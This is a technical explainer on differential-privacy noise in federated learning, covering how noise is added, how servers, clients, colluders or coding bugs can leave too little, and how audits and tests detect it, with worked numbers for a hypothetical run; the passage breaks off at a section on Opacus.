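# Detecting missing or faulty differential-privacy noise in federated learning

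## How noise protects the participants in federated learning

Federated learning, named in 2016, trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners, called clients. Clients may be phones or organisations such as hospitals and banks. Each client trains on its own data and sends only an update, meaning a proposed change to the model, to a central server that coordinates the work. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) lists Google's phone keyboard and Apple's "Hey Siri" detector among the early uses. According to the paper, a typical project on phones involves 50 to 5,000 devices in each round of training and takes 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days.

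Even when the raw data stays on the phone, the finished model can reveal traces of it. *Protecting Trained Models in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, an article from the US standards agency NIST, cites an experiment in which researchers extracted social security numbers from trained language models. The attack failed on models trained with differential privacy, which adds random noise during training.

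### One round of training

A round starts when the server chooses a group of clients and sends them the current model. Each client runs some training steps on its own data and subtracts the model it received from the model it now has. The difference, one number for each parameter, is its update. The server adds up the updates, divides by the number of clients and adds the result to the shared model. The next round starts from this new model.

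Differential privacy adds two operations to this loop. The first, clipping, limits the length of each update, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the length exceeds a fixed limit called the clip norm, the client (or the server, if it can see individual updates) scales the whole update down to that length. With a clip norm of 1, an update of length 5 is scaled to a fifth of its size, and one of length 0.4 is unchanged. The second operation adds noise to the sum of the updates by adding to each entry an independent random number from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero. Averaging and updating then continue as before.

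Clipping is necessary because noise of a fixed size can hide only a contribution of bounded size. Without clipping, one client with unusual data could send an update a thousand times longer than anyone else's, which would stand out despite any noise chosen in advance. The most the sum can change when one client's contribution is added or removed is called the sensitivity, and after clipping it equals the clip norm. Engineers therefore state the amount of noise as a noise multiplier, which is the standard deviation of the noise on the sum divided by the clip norm.

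### What the guarantee means

Differential privacy compares two training runs of which only one takes place. In one run a given client contributes; in the other the group is the same except that this client's data is missing. Call the two neighbouring groups D and D′ and the training process M. The process is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair, in either order, and for every set S of possible results,

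Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The data is fixed, and the probabilities come from the randomness in the process. A small epsilon means every result is almost as likely without the client as with it. Delta is a small allowance for rare results where this does not hold. Avent and colleagues point out that protecting a whole client is a stronger guarantee than protecting a single record, since one client may hold many records.

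The same inequality limits what an attacker can find out. Suppose the attacker looks at the result and guesses whether a certain client took part, and let S be the set of results that lead to the answer "yes". The probability on the left is then the attacker's true-positive rate and the one on the right is the false-positive rate, so

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ.

With epsilon at 1 and delta at one in a million, an attacker who wrongly identifies 1% of absent clients as participants can correctly identify at most about 2.7% of the actual participants. (Privacy audits use this inequality in reverse to infer a lower bound on epsilon from a successful attack.) The limit holds even against the attacker described in *One-Shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning* (Andrew, Kairouz and colleagues, 2023), who knows all the other users' data, every detail of the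 algorithm and every intermediate model, but not the values of the noise. The noise must stay secret because anyone who knows it can subtract it.

Later processing of the noisy result cannot weaken the privacy guarantee, as long as it makes no further use of the private data. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) lists this property, called post-processing, among the basic properties of differential privacy. The operator, the organisation that runs the server, may therefore compress the model, publish it or train it further on public text. It may also use the publicly known distribution of the noise to bring a noisy sum somewhat closer to the true one. *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (Balle and Wang, 2018) shows large gains in accuracy from doing so.

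Balle and Wang also supply the exact link between noise and guarantee. For one release of a sum with noise multiplier σ, the (ε, δ) guarantee holds if and only if

Φ(1/(2σ) − εσ) − e^ε · Φ(−1/(2σ) − εσ) ≤ δ,

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below t. The number of parameters does not appear in the formula. Gaussian noise is equally strong in every direction, and one client's update pushes the sum in only one.

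### The example run

The worked examples from here on use a hypothetical training run. It trains a model with 1,000,000 parameters for 100 rounds, with 1,000 clients in each round. No client takes part twice, so 100,000 clients contribute. The clip norm is 1 and the noise multiplier is 4.22, with fresh noise in every round. Neighbouring groups differ in one client, whose update is either present or replaced by zeros.

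With σ = 4.22 and ε = 1, the first term of the formula is Φ(−4.10), about 0.0000205, and the second is e × Φ(−4.34), about 0.0000195. The difference is about one in a million, so the run has an epsilon of 1 at a delta of 10⁻⁶. Andrew and colleagues calibrated their tests with the same formula, and their figures include the first three rows below.

| Noise multiplier | Epsilon at delta 10⁻⁶ | Limit on true positives at 1% false positives | What the best possible attack achieves there |
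|---|---|---|---|
| 4.22 | 1 | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| 1.54 | 3 | 20% | 4.7% |
| 0.54 | 10 | no limit | 32% |
| 0 | no finite value | no limit | 100% |

The last column follows from a proof by Pillutla and colleagues that telling the two runs apart is at least as hard as telling whether a number was drawn from a bell curve centred on 0 or one centred on 1/σ. The centres are 0.24 standard deviations apart at a multiplier of 4.22, where the curves nearly coincide, and 1.85 apart at a multiplier of 0.54. The figures describe the worst case, in which a client's update has the maximum length of 1.

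Without noise, the definition cannot be satisfied. An attacker who knows everyone else's data can compute the sum with and without the client and check which one matches the output. Let S contain only the sum with the client. The probability on the left of the inequality is then 1 and the one on the right is 0, so no finite epsilon satisfies it.

A model can still learn under this noise because clients' contributions add up when they agree. One client moves the sum by at most 1, while a thousand clients who all push in the same direction move it by as much as 1,000. The noise in that direction has a standard deviation of 4.22 in both cases, so it hides a single client's contribution but not what many clients have in common.

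An epsilon is incomplete without its definition of neighbours. If two groups are neighbours when one client is swapped for another, the sum can change by 2 instead of 1, and the same noise in the same run gives an epsilon of about 2.1.

### Many rounds, one participation

A client who takes part repeatedly gives the attacker several noisy observations of the same data, and the privacy loss accumulates through composition. With fresh Gaussian noise in every round, k participations cause the same privacy loss as one participation with √k times the sensitivity. A client who joined all 100 rounds of the example run would have the same protection as a client who joined one round with a noise multiplier of 0.422, which gives an epsilon of about 13.5. Bringing epsilon back to 1 would take a multiplier of 42.2.

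The example run avoids this because each client appears only once. A client's update in round 7 still influences the rest of training, because it changes the model that every later client starts from. But that model already contains the noise of round 7, so whatever later clients compute from it counts as post-processing of the noisy result. Pillutla and colleagues prove that, with Gaussian noise, the analysis may treat the later models as fixed in advance, so that changing one client's data changes only one update. The client therefore loses no more privacy over the whole run than in one application of the Gaussian mechanism. Andrew and colleagues rely on this in their main experiment, where each of 341,000 clients takes part in exactly one round. The bound holds even if the attacker sees all the intermediate models and knows the round in which the client appeared.

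Real systems often have to use the same client more than once. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes an English keyboard model that Google trained with 6,500 devices a round. Over 5,000 rounds, one device could take part up to eight times in Google's older system and up to three times in its newer one. For the same privacy target, the older system would have needed a noise multiplier of 9.54, while the newer one needed 5.16.

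Those keyboard models also use a different pattern of noise from the example run, which follows DP-SGD, the standard method of clipping each contribution and adding independent noise at every step. The alternative, DP-FTRL, correlates the noise between rounds so that part of it cancels. In its simplest form, the noise in round t is z_t − λz_{t−1}, a new draw minus a fraction λ of the previous one. Because a model is the running total of its updates, the cancellation reduces the accumulated noise, but each draw must be larger to give the same privacy. Pillutla and colleagues give formulas for clients who take part once. Over 100 rounds at equal privacy, they calculate a worst squared error in the running total of 400 with independent noise and at most about 42 with λ = 0.9. The server must keep track of earlier noise, and calculating epsilon requires knowing how the noise is correlated between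 rounds as well as how much is added in each.

### Who adds the noise

With central noise, the server sums the clipped updates and then adds noise once. This gives the best accuracy for a given epsilon, but clients have to trust the operator to add the noise and, where the server receives individual updates, not to exploit them first. *Differential Privacy*, a documentation page for the widely used federated-learning framework Flower, states that central noise requires trust in the server.

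Local noise removes that need, because each client adds enough noise to hide its own update before sending it and has to trust only the software on its own device. But the sum is much noisier, because it includes the noise from every client. If each of the 1,000 clients in the example run added noise with a standard deviation of 4.22, the noise in the sum would have a standard deviation of 4.22 × √1000, or about 133, which is 32 times as much as with central noise. Avent and colleagues note that companies using local noise have compensated with very large numbers of reports, up to a billion in one case.

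Distributed noise is a compromise in which each client adds a small share of the noise. With 1,000 clients, each share has a standard deviation of 4.22/√1000, or about 0.13, and the sum of the shares has the full standard deviation of 4.22. One share would barely protect a single update on its own, giving it an epsilon of about 63. The scheme therefore depends on secure aggregation, a protocol that lets the server learn the sum of the updates but not any individual update. In a common design, every pair of clients agrees on a string of random numbers, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. Each masked update looks random to the server, and the masks cancel when the server adds the updates together. Secure aggregation without noise gives no differential privacy, because the server still learns the exact sum.

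With distributed noise, a client must trust the protocol and the other clients, whose shares make up almost all of the noise protecting it, but it need not trust the server to add any. NIST likewise says that the model has enough noise if each participant adds its part correctly. Kairouz, Liu and Steinke (2021), in *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, built a complete system with a whole-number version of Gaussian noise, which suits the protocol's arithmetic. It essentially matched the accuracy of central noise while using less than 16 bits for each value. Wei, Nait-Abdesselam and Jammine (2026), in *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation*, describe a mixed design in which clients add local noise and then split the noisy update into random-looking pieces for several servers.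 They report much better accuracy than with local noise alone.

Google's older system, as Daly and colleagues describe it, combined secure aggregation with distributed noise because the server was untrusted. Device owners could, with substantial effort, inspect the software on their phones, but they could not verify what ran on the server. The newer system goes back to central noise and runs the training inside a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area of a processor designed to keep out even the machine's operator.

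### Why the finished model does not show the noise

Differential privacy is a property of a process. The survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) attributes the property to the algorithm and states that a dataset cannot have it. By the same reasoning, a model file cannot have it either, because the definition compares how likely each result is under two different groups of clients, and a file is one result from one group.

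Suppose an operator ran the example without noise and got a particular list of a million numbers. An honest run could in principle produce the same list, because Gaussian noise can take any value. So could a program that ignores its input and always prints that list, which is perfectly private because no client's data affects its output. The privacy guarantee differs across these three cases even though the file is the same. Someone who had every client's update could recompute the noiseless model and measure how far the published model is from it, but outsiders do not have the updates, and under secure aggregation neither does the server.

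A model with too little noise performs better, so poor accuracy won't expose the problem, and the operator has a motive to add too little. Andrew and colleagues trained a word-prediction model on posts from the website Stack Overflow, with 167 clients a round. It predicted 25.3% of words correctly without noise, 24.0% with a noise multiplier of 0.064 and 20.6% with a multiplier of 0.234. Even the multiplier of 0.234 gives an epsilon of about 29, a far weaker guarantee than the example run's. According to NIST, larger models need more noise, although fine-tuning a model already trained on public data can close most of the accuracy gap.

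An operator can recover accuracy while keeping the promised noise by recruiting more clients. Daly and colleagues measure signal strength as the number of clients in a round divided by the noise multiplier, which gives 1,000/4.22, or 237, for the example run. Quietly lowering the multiplier to 0.54 would raise the signal strength to 1,852, but it would also raise epsilon from 1 to 10. Reaching 1,852 with the promised noise would take about 7,800 clients a round, or 780,000 over the whole run instead of 100,000.

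## Who can leave the noise out, and how

Any party that generates noise can leave it out, so the possible failures depend on who generates it. *SoK* (Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann, 2026) systematically reviews 22 works that combine cryptography with differential privacy in joint training. The designs include central noise, distributed noise shares, and noise that several servers draw together inside a cryptographic protocol. Distributed shares were the most common choice because they add the least overhead, but they make the privacy guarantee depend on many parties who cannot see what the others did. Coding errors can cause the same failures.

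### The server

With central noise, the operator can skip the noise step. Each round's exact sum then goes into the model, and no finite epsilon holds. The operator can also add too little noise, as in the earlier case where a multiplier of 0.54 raised epsilon to 10, or keep the same noise but raise the clipping bound. If the operator of the example run clips updates at 2 instead of 1, noise with a standard deviation of 4.22 gives a multiplier of only 2.11, and epsilon rises to about 2.1.

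Missing noise can be detected by comparing successive models, but not from the last model alone. In the example run, the noise added to each sum is a list of a million numbers with a Euclidean length of about 4.22 × √1,000,000, or 4,220. After division by 1,000, the noise changes the model by a length of about 4.22, while the clients' average update contributes at most 1. If two successive models differ by a length of only 0.8, the promised noise cannot have been added. This check does not detect loosened clipping, which leaves the noise at full size, but the program and its settings contain evidence of it.

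Two other deviations leave every published model as promised. In one, the operator adds the noise and publishes the noisy model, but also keeps the raw sum or passes it on. Participants' data still has the promised protection against people who see only the published model. However, the guarantee has to cover everything the process releases, and the noise does not limit what someone with the raw sum can learn about that data.

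In the other, the operator keeps the seed, a short number from which a computer generates the whole sequence of random values. *Dordis* (Jiang, Wang and Chen, 2024) gives 20 bytes as an example of a seed's size, which does not depend on the size of the model. Anyone with the seeds and the successive models of the example run can regenerate all 100 million noise values, subtract them and recover each round's exact sum. The only traces of either deviation would be stored copies or records of data transfers, which the operator controls.

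Clients see none of this. Takagi and Hasegawa (2025), in *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting*, point out that a dishonest server can learn more than clients expect without their noticing. (With DP-FTRL, a server can even repeat a round with different clients to expose the correlated noise.)

### Clients that add nothing

With distributed noise, the variances of the clients' independent shares add up. The sum in the example run needs a variance of 4.22², or 17.8, so each of the 1,000 clients adds noise with a variance of 0.0178. If half the clients add nothing, the total variance halves to 8.9, the noise multiplier falls to 2.98 and epsilon rises from 1 to about 1.5. If 90% add nothing, the multiplier falls to 1.33 and epsilon rises to about 3.5. The protection declines gradually because the multiplier is proportional to the square root of the number of clients that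 add noise.

This loss affects every client in the round, including those that added their shares of the noise. *Efficient Differentially Private Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Stevens, Skalka and colleagues, 2021) assumes that a majority of clients are honest and states the weaker guarantee that holds when only half the noise variance is present. *DP-Hype* (2025), a protocol in which clients vote on training settings, counters the same attack on its votes by having the other clients add extra noise.

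Secure aggregation hides each client's update, so even an obvious shortfall in the summed noise can't be traced to particular clients from the sum alone. If half the clients' noise shares are missing, the noise in the sum has a length of about 2,980 instead of 4,220, which is easy to see. A single missing share shortens it by about 0.05%, less than its ordinary random variation of 0.07%. The evidence of which clients left out their noise is on their own devices, in the software that should have drawn it. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* mentions one possible safeguard, attesting that each client added its contribution secretly and correctly.

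With local noise, a client that omits its noise exposes only its own update, because the others have already added noise to theirs. The omission is also easy to see if the server receives the updates individually. In the example run, an update has a length of about 4,220 with full local noise and at most 1 without noise. But if the client is a hospital, its patients lose privacy, although they had no part in the decision.

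### Colluding and Sybil clients

Fu and Wang (2024) explain in *Benchmarking Secure Sampling Protocols for Differential Privacy* that clients can add their noise shares correctly, then collude by pooling the values they drew and subtracting them from the result. If half the clients in the example run collude, the noise they cannot remove has a multiplier of 2.98, the same as if they had added none. Their subtraction weakens the protection only against the colluders, whereas omitted noise weakens it against everyone who sees the model. Collusion also leaves no statistical trace, because every share has the right size and distribution. Only the messages in which the colluders exchanged their values could reveal it.

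A server can manufacture its own colluders. Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy*, built an attack that targets one user at a time:

1. The server registers Sybil clients, devices that look like ordinary participants but are under its control.
2. For one round it selects the target and fills every other place with Sybils.
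3. It sends out a model whose weights it has altered so that updates reveal more of the training data.
4. The Sybils return zeros and add no noise.
5. Secure aggregation works correctly, but the sum is just the target's update with the target's own small share of noise.

In the example run this would take 999 Sybils, and the target's own share of the noise would leave it with an epsilon of about 63. Boenisch and colleagues recovered images and text with high fidelity from updates protected in this way. Adding Sybils is realistic, since Google researchers once added 189 of them to the live training system for the company's keyboard. That number could fill a small round, though not one with 1,000 clients. According to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, instead of creating fake devices, a server could preferentially select devices that an attacker has already compromised.

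The attack needs only a few rounds, and the server can run the rest honestly to get a useful model. Boenisch and colleagues also consider a handful of employees carrying it out without the company's approval, since two or three people can often approve a code change. Afterwards, the only evidence might be the list of devices in the round, their registration records and, if the target's software saved it, the altered model. The server holds the first two and can discard the round's result. Boenisch and colleagues conclude that people should take part only if they trust the server or add enough noise locally to protect themselves.

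### The price of surplus noise

Collusion is so hard to detect that the main defence is to add more noise in advance. If a fraction α of the noise shares may be missing or known to an attacker, each client multiplies the variance of its share by 1/(1 − α) so that the remaining shares still supply the promised total variance. To tolerate collusion by half the clients, each client doubles the variance of its share. The table applies this rule to the example run.

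| Shares missing or known to the attacker | Multiplier left without surplus | Epsilon | Increase in each share's variance to restore epsilon 1 | Multiplier if every share is present and secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3.27 | 1.3 | 1.67 times | 5.45 |
| 50% | 2.98 | 1.5 | 2 times | 5.97 |
| 90% | 1.33 | 3.5 | 10 times | 13.3 |
| 999 of 1,000 | 0.13 | 63 | 1,000 times | 133 |

The last row is the same as local noise, since each client adds enough noise to protect itself without anyone's help. The extra noise reduces accuracy even if every client is honest. To tolerate collusion by half the clients and keep its signal strength of 237, the example run would need about 1,414 clients a round instead of 1,000.

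Fu and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Continuous Noise Sampling for Multi-Party Differential Privacy*, conclude from earlier work that when parties add local shares of the noise and t of the N parties are corrupt, either privacy or accuracy always suffers by a factor of 1 − t/N. The parties can instead draw the noise jointly inside a cryptographic protocol, so that none of them knows it. In Fu and Wang's early tests with two parties, an existing method for doing this took about 61 seconds to draw a single Gaussian value. Their own method is 190 to 1,317 times as fast as methods of that kind.

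A check on each share could replace some of the surplus. In their 2024 paper, Fu and Wang run a statistical test inside the encrypted computation. It measures the largest gap between the submitted noise's distribution and the required one, and rejects the noise if the gap is too wide. Applied to each share separately, the test can identify a party that submitted zeros, or one that submitted far too much noise to ruin the result. At the paper's 5% threshold, about 50 of 1,000 honest clients would fail in each round. With a million values in each share, a much lower threshold would reject far fewer of them and still catch a share of zeros.

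The test needs the noise as a separate input, so it does not work when clients mix noise into their updates before sending them. It cannot detect collusion, because the colluders' shares are properly random. It also cannot detect two servers whose noise values cancel out even though each value looks valid, a case that *VDDP* (2025) describes.

### Clients that drop out

Phones lose their connection or run low on battery, and when a client drops out, its share of the noise is lost. If 400 of the 1,000 clients in a round of the example run drop out, epsilon for the others rises to about 1.3, although nobody cheated. Colluders further reduce the noise that protects the remaining clients. The privacy analysis in *Lightweight Federated Learning with Differential Privacy and Straggler Resilience* (2024) therefore leaves out the noise that colluders reveal and considers only clients who neither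 collude nor miss the deadline. With 300 dropouts and 200 colluders, the example run is again left with half its shares and an epsilon of 1.5.

Unlike the other failures, dropouts normally leave a clear record, because the server knows which updates arrived. An honest operator can recalculate epsilon from the number of updates received. Compensating for the missing noise is harder. Jiang and colleagues simulated a run with 16 clients a round, using behaviour data from real mobile devices, and dropouts raised epsilon from the planned 6 to 8.6 after 150 rounds. Planning for 20% dropouts still gave 7.2. Planning for 80% brought epsilon down to 2.3, but on a harder image task it cut accuracy from 32.7% to 5.9%. Having the server add the missing noise doesn't help if clients distrust the server.

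The Dordis system lets clients add surplus noise and removes the excess once the number of dropouts is known. In a round with four clients that needs a total noise variance of 1 and has to tolerate two dropouts, each client adds noise with a variance of 1/2, so that two remaining clients would supply the required total. Each client builds this noise from three independent parts with variances of 1/4, 1/12 and 1/6.

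- If nobody drops out, the server removes the parts of 1/12 and 1/6. Four clients with 1/4 each supply the total of 1.
- If one client drops out, the server removes only the parts of 1/6. Each of the three survivors has 1/4 + 1/12, or 1/3, left.
- If two drop out, the server removes nothing, and the two survivors have 1/2 each.

For n clients and a target variance of σ², the permanent part of each client's noise has a variance of σ²/n, and the k-th removable part has σ²/((n − k + 1)(n − k)). This equals σ²/(n − k) − σ²/(n − k + 1), so after d dropouts the variances of each survivor's remaining parts add up to σ²/(n − d), and the n − d survivors together supply exactly σ². To tolerate 400 dropouts, each client in the example run would add noise with a variance of 0.0297 instead of 0.0178, divided into 401 parts. After 100 dropouts, the server would remove 300 parts from each of the 900 survivors,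 and the total variance would again be 17.8.

The server can subtract a part of the noise once it has the seed that generated it. Each client generates every part from a separate seed. Before sending its update, the client splits the seeds of the removable parts into pieces and distributes them among the other clients, so that a large enough group can rebuild a seed if its owner drops out. It never shares the seed of the permanent part. After the server has computed the sum, the remaining clients send it the seeds of the excess parts, and the server regenerates those parts and subtracts them.

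A dishonest server could under-report dropouts to obtain more seeds. If the system tolerates the loss of 60% of the clients, this could leave as little as 40% of the target variance. To prevent this, each client signs the round number when it sends its update, and the server has to show these signatures to the surviving clients, which stop the protocol if the signatures do not match the server's list. The server would have to forge a signature to pass off a missing client as present.

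Jiang and colleagues tested Dordis on two image tasks and one language task. When 40% of clients dropped out, ordinary distributed noise gave epsilons between 8.2 and 8.7, while Dordis stayed at the target of 6 and lost at most 0.9 percentage points of accuracy. Before other speed improvements were applied, Dordis lengthened a round by up to 34% with no dropouts and by up to 12% when 30% of clients dropped out. All parties followed the protocol in these tests, so the claim that Dordis protects against a dishonest server relies on the signatures and a proof.

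That proof allows for only limited collusion. Clients increase their noise variance by a factor of t/(t − c), where t is the number of clients needed to rebuild a seed and c is the number of colluders the system should tolerate. With t at 600 and c at 10, the example run would need 1.7% more variance. But the proof also requires 2t to exceed the number of clients plus the number of colluders, so in that run, with 1,000 clients, it covers at most 199 colluders. Jiang and colleagues consider large-scale collusion unlikely, since even 1% of Apple's two billion devices would be 20 million. They rely on cryptographic identities to stop a server from inventing clients. This defence depends on the issuer of the identities being independent of the operator, because an operator who can register its own devices can still create Sybils.

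### Who gains from omitting noise

The operator gains accuracy from weaker noise, while the clients lose privacy. When many clients share the noise, one client that omits its share changes little. In the example run, this removes 0.1% of the variance and raises everyone's epsilon from 1 to about 1.0005, with an equally small gain in accuracy. A client has more to gain in a small group. If four hospitals share the noise and one adds none, the variance falls by a quarter and epsilon rises to about 1.2. That hospital gets a better model but weakens the others' privacy. All four hospitals have the same incentive, and if they all act on it, no noise is added.

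Game theory suggests that clients who add their own noise will add too much rather than too little. Hong and Duan (2023), in *Regulating Clients' Noise Adding in Federated Learning without Verification*, assume that each client weighs its own privacy loss, which falls as it adds noise, against the error of the shared model, which rises. Clients add too much noise because each ignores the harm that the error does to the others. Hong and Duan prove that the combined harm from privacy loss and model error can exceed the achievable minimum by an unlimited factor. *JSAM* (2026) mentions a reputation system designed to identify "rogue" clients of this kind. Their excess noise makes the model worse for everyone but does not expose anyone's data.

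Hong and Duan's remedy is to charge each client an amount that grows with the squared distance between its update and the average update, minus a fixed payment. In their model, this leads clients to choose the amount of noise that is best for the group, without the server having to verify how much they added. But the charge does not protect against missing noise, because a client that adds none will usually be closer to the average and pay less. The server must also see individual updates, which secure aggregation prevents.

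Zhao and Chen (2026), in *Multi-Agent Privacy Game in Federated Learning*, discuss a variant in which clients perturb their finished local models and every equilibrium has zero perturbation. This is weak evidence that real clients would add nothing. The result comes from setting the slope of each client's cost to zero. But the cost includes a term that falls as the perturbation grows, so the point where the slope is zero may not be the client's best choice. Zhao and Chen treat the variant as degenerate and study a different game.

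Some schemes reward clients for adding less noise. In *Strategic Incentivization for Locally Differentially Private Federated Learning* (Pagoti, Sinha and Sural, 2025), clients choose their own epsilon and earn more tokens for a higher one. They need tokens to obtain the updated model, and unused tokens expire. The scheme does not verify the reported epsilon, so a client could report a high one, collect the tokens and add more noise than that epsilon implies. Pagoti and colleagues consider this unlikely because the tokens have no monetary value and the extra noise would damage the model the client wants.

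## Coding errors that leave too little noise, and tests that find them

An operator who intends to add the promised noise can still add too little because of a coding error. Developers have no reason to look for such an error, because too little noise doesn't make the model worse the way too much noise does.

Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) tested 12 open-source privacy libraries in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*. They report that most of these mistakes are in the surrounding code that clips the data, sets the noise level and tracks epsilon, rather than in the functions that draw the noise. The table shows one error of each kind in the example run, where the promised epsilon is 1.

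| Kind of error | Instance in the example run | Actual epsilon |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong sensitivity | The program clips each record's contribution at 1 instead of each client's update, and a client holds ten records | 13.5 |
| Wrong noise scale | The program calculates the noise for the mean but adds it to the sum | about 29,000 |
| Private data steering supposedly public code | The program divides the noisy sum by the number of clients who actually took part | about 7 |
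| Wrong accounting | Each client takes part twice, but the program counts one participation | 1.5 |
| Weak random numbers | An outsider can predict the noise | no finite value |

The noise-scale error is easy to make because there are two correct ways to compute a noisy average. The program can add noise with a standard deviation of 4.22 to the sum and then divide by 1,000, or it can divide first and add noise with a standard deviation of 0.00422 to the mean. If one part of the program calculates the noise for the mean and another part adds it to the sum, the noise is 1,000 times too small, and the noise multiplier is only 0.00422, which gives practically no protection. The reverse mistake makes the noise 1,000 times too large, and the model learns nothing.

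A similar error can occur when each client adds a share of the noise. For a total noise multiplier of 4.22 across 1,000 clients, each client's share should be 4.22/√1000. A program that divides by 1,000 instead produces a total multiplier of only 0.13 and an epsilon of about 63.

### Protecting a record or protecting a client

Opacus, Meta's library for private training, clips the gradient of each training example, which determines how that example would change the model. Its privacy guarantee therefore covers individual examples, whereas guarantees in federated learning usually cover all of a client's data.

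Suppose each client in the example run takes one training step, clips the contribution of each of its ten records at 1 and sends the sum. The noise of 4.22 gives each record an epsilon of 1. But removing the client removes all ten records and can change the sum by 10, so the client's noise multiplier is only 0.422 and its epsilon is about 13.5. With 50 records per client, the client's epsilon would be about 126.

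The same code is correct if the operator promised to protect records but wrong if the operator promised to protect clients, so an auditor has to know which was promised before testing the code. In a hospital, possibly neither unit fits, because patients need the protection and one patient may have several records.

Cebere and colleagues repeatedly found libraries that did not make clear whether neighbouring datasets differ by removing a record or by replacing one. The choice changes epsilon and determines what the program may treat as public. Replacing a record leaves the dataset's size unchanged, so the program can use that size freely, but removing one changes the size, which must then be treated as private. Cebere and colleagues recommend that accounting software make developers choose a definition, as Google's does.

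### The record-and-replay test

The obvious way to test a private program is to run it many times on two neighbouring datasets and try to tell the outputs apart. This can take an impractical number of runs for a long program with many outputs, and a positive result does not show where the mistake is. Cebere and colleagues instead inspect the program as it runs. Their method relies on the fact that private data should influence a correct program only through the inputs to its noise functions. Once the outputs of those functions are fixed, everything else should be the same for both datasets.

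Their test has five steps:

1. The developer marks each noise function in the program, along with its private input and its declared sensitivity. The developer also marks values that should not depend on private data, such as the number of rounds.
2. The tool runs the program on one dataset. At each call to a noise function, it records the function's settings, input and output, and the state of the random-number generator.
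3. The tool runs the program again on a neighbouring dataset. At each call, it checks that the program is calling the same function with the same settings and records the new input. It then returns the output from the first run instead of drawing new noise.
4. For each call, the tool measures the distance between the two inputs. If this exceeds the declared sensitivity, the program has a bug at that call.
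5. If the developer does not trust a noise function, the tool runs that function many times on each of the two recorded inputs. It estimates the privacy loss from how well a classifier can tell the two sets of outputs apart, and combines the losses from all calls into an overall epsilon.

Freezing the outputs in step 3 makes the comparison fair. In federated training, a different noisy sum in round 1 produces a different model, which changes all the updates in round 2. This change is harmless post-processing, but it would look like a leak. With the noisy sum frozen, both runs start round 2 from the same model, so any remaining difference must come from the private data.

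Erb and Fitzsimons, in *Research post*, illustrate the comparison using a program that counts records, doubles the count and adds noise. Its developer forgot about the doubling and declared a sensitivity of 1. On neighbouring datasets of three and four records, the noise function receives 6 and 8. These values differ by 2, so the declared sensitivity is too low.

The same comparison can catch the noise-scale error in the example run. If the program declares a sensitivity of 0.001, which is correct for the mean, but passes the sum to the noise function, the two inputs can differ by 1. The measured distance is then 1,000 times the declared limit if the test data includes an update of full length. If the program instead declares the correct sensitivity of 1 and only the standard deviation is wrong, the distance is within the declared limit. The tool then finds the error by calculating epsilon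 from the noise function's actual settings or by sampling the function as in step 5.

The first four steps need only two runs of the program, so developers can repeat the test whenever they change the code. Sampling also takes less computation than testing the whole program because it repeats only the noise function, not the training before it. The sample test that Cebere and colleagues publish draws 100,000 values.

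### What the test found in 12 libraries

Cebere and colleagues report 13 privacy violations, and the table lists the main ones. Most of the libraries produce statistics or synthetic data (artificial records that imitate a private dataset).

| Library and component | Fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| SmartNoise SDK, covariance | Limits outliers in a copy of the data, then uses the original | One outlier can exceed the declared sensitivity by any amount |
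| Diffprivlib, linear regression | Uses a feature's lower limit twice and ignores the upper limit | The declared sensitivity can be too small, or even zero |
| Diffprivlib, logistic regression | Takes the list of possible classes from the private data | The model reveals whether a rare class occurs |
| Private-PGM, JAM algorithm | Declares a sensitivity below the true value of 4 | Selection steps are less random than promised |
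| Synthcity, PrivBayes algorithm | Uses a formula for the noise scale that can reach zero | The program can release exact values |
| MOSTLY AI engine | Runs two noise steps at full epsilon but counts one | The true epsilon can be twice the reported one |
| dpmm, PrivBayes and AIM algorithms | Takes the range of values from the private data | One extreme record changes the set of possible outputs |
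| Opacus, DP-SGD | Calculates a divisor from the private dataset size | The size of the updates can reveal whether a record is present |

Synthcity's fault comes closest to leaving the noise out. The algorithm makes the noise proportional to the number of features in the data minus a setting called K. If the data has five features and the user sets K to 5, the difference is zero and the program adds no noise. The algorithm also uses an exact private score to decide which branch of the code to run.

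Another fault, a missing logarithm in SmartNoise SQL's accounting formula, makes the calculated epsilon far too large, so the program falls back on a more cautious formula. As a result, users get better privacy than the program reports but may add more noise than they need.

The test found no bugs in JAX-Privacy (Google's DP-SGD software), PipelineDP, or the two OpenDP algorithms and one Google clustering algorithm that Cebere and colleagues tried. They tested only some of each library's functions. In the faulty components, they stopped at the first bug, so those components may contain more.

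They also tested six of the libraries with infinite values and NaN, the code for an undefined number. Only Google's library handled both consistently. NaN can get past clipping because every comparison with it is false. If a federated client sent an update containing NaN, a program that shortens updates only when their length is greater than 1 would leave it unchanged. The NaN would then spread to the sum, and adding noise would not hide it.

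None of the 12 libraries is a federated-learning framework, so the findings do not measure how common such errors are in those frameworks. Cebere and colleagues excluded programs that run on several machines because the test has to control the random-number generator in every process. A developer could still run the server and a few artificial clients as one local program and test that. The test would cover the clipping, noise and accounting code, but not the communication between real devices.

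A pass means only that the tool found no violation for the datasets and code paths it tried. The test can miss a branch that runs only for unusual data, a failure that happens once in 10,000 runs, or a private value the developer forgot to mark. It also applies only to the code the auditor has, so an operator could pass it with one program and train the model with another.

### The divisor in Opacus

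Dividing a noisy sum by a fixed number is post-processing and does not weaken privacy, but dividing it by a number that depends on private data can leak information. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) shows that this leak grows with the number of model parameters.

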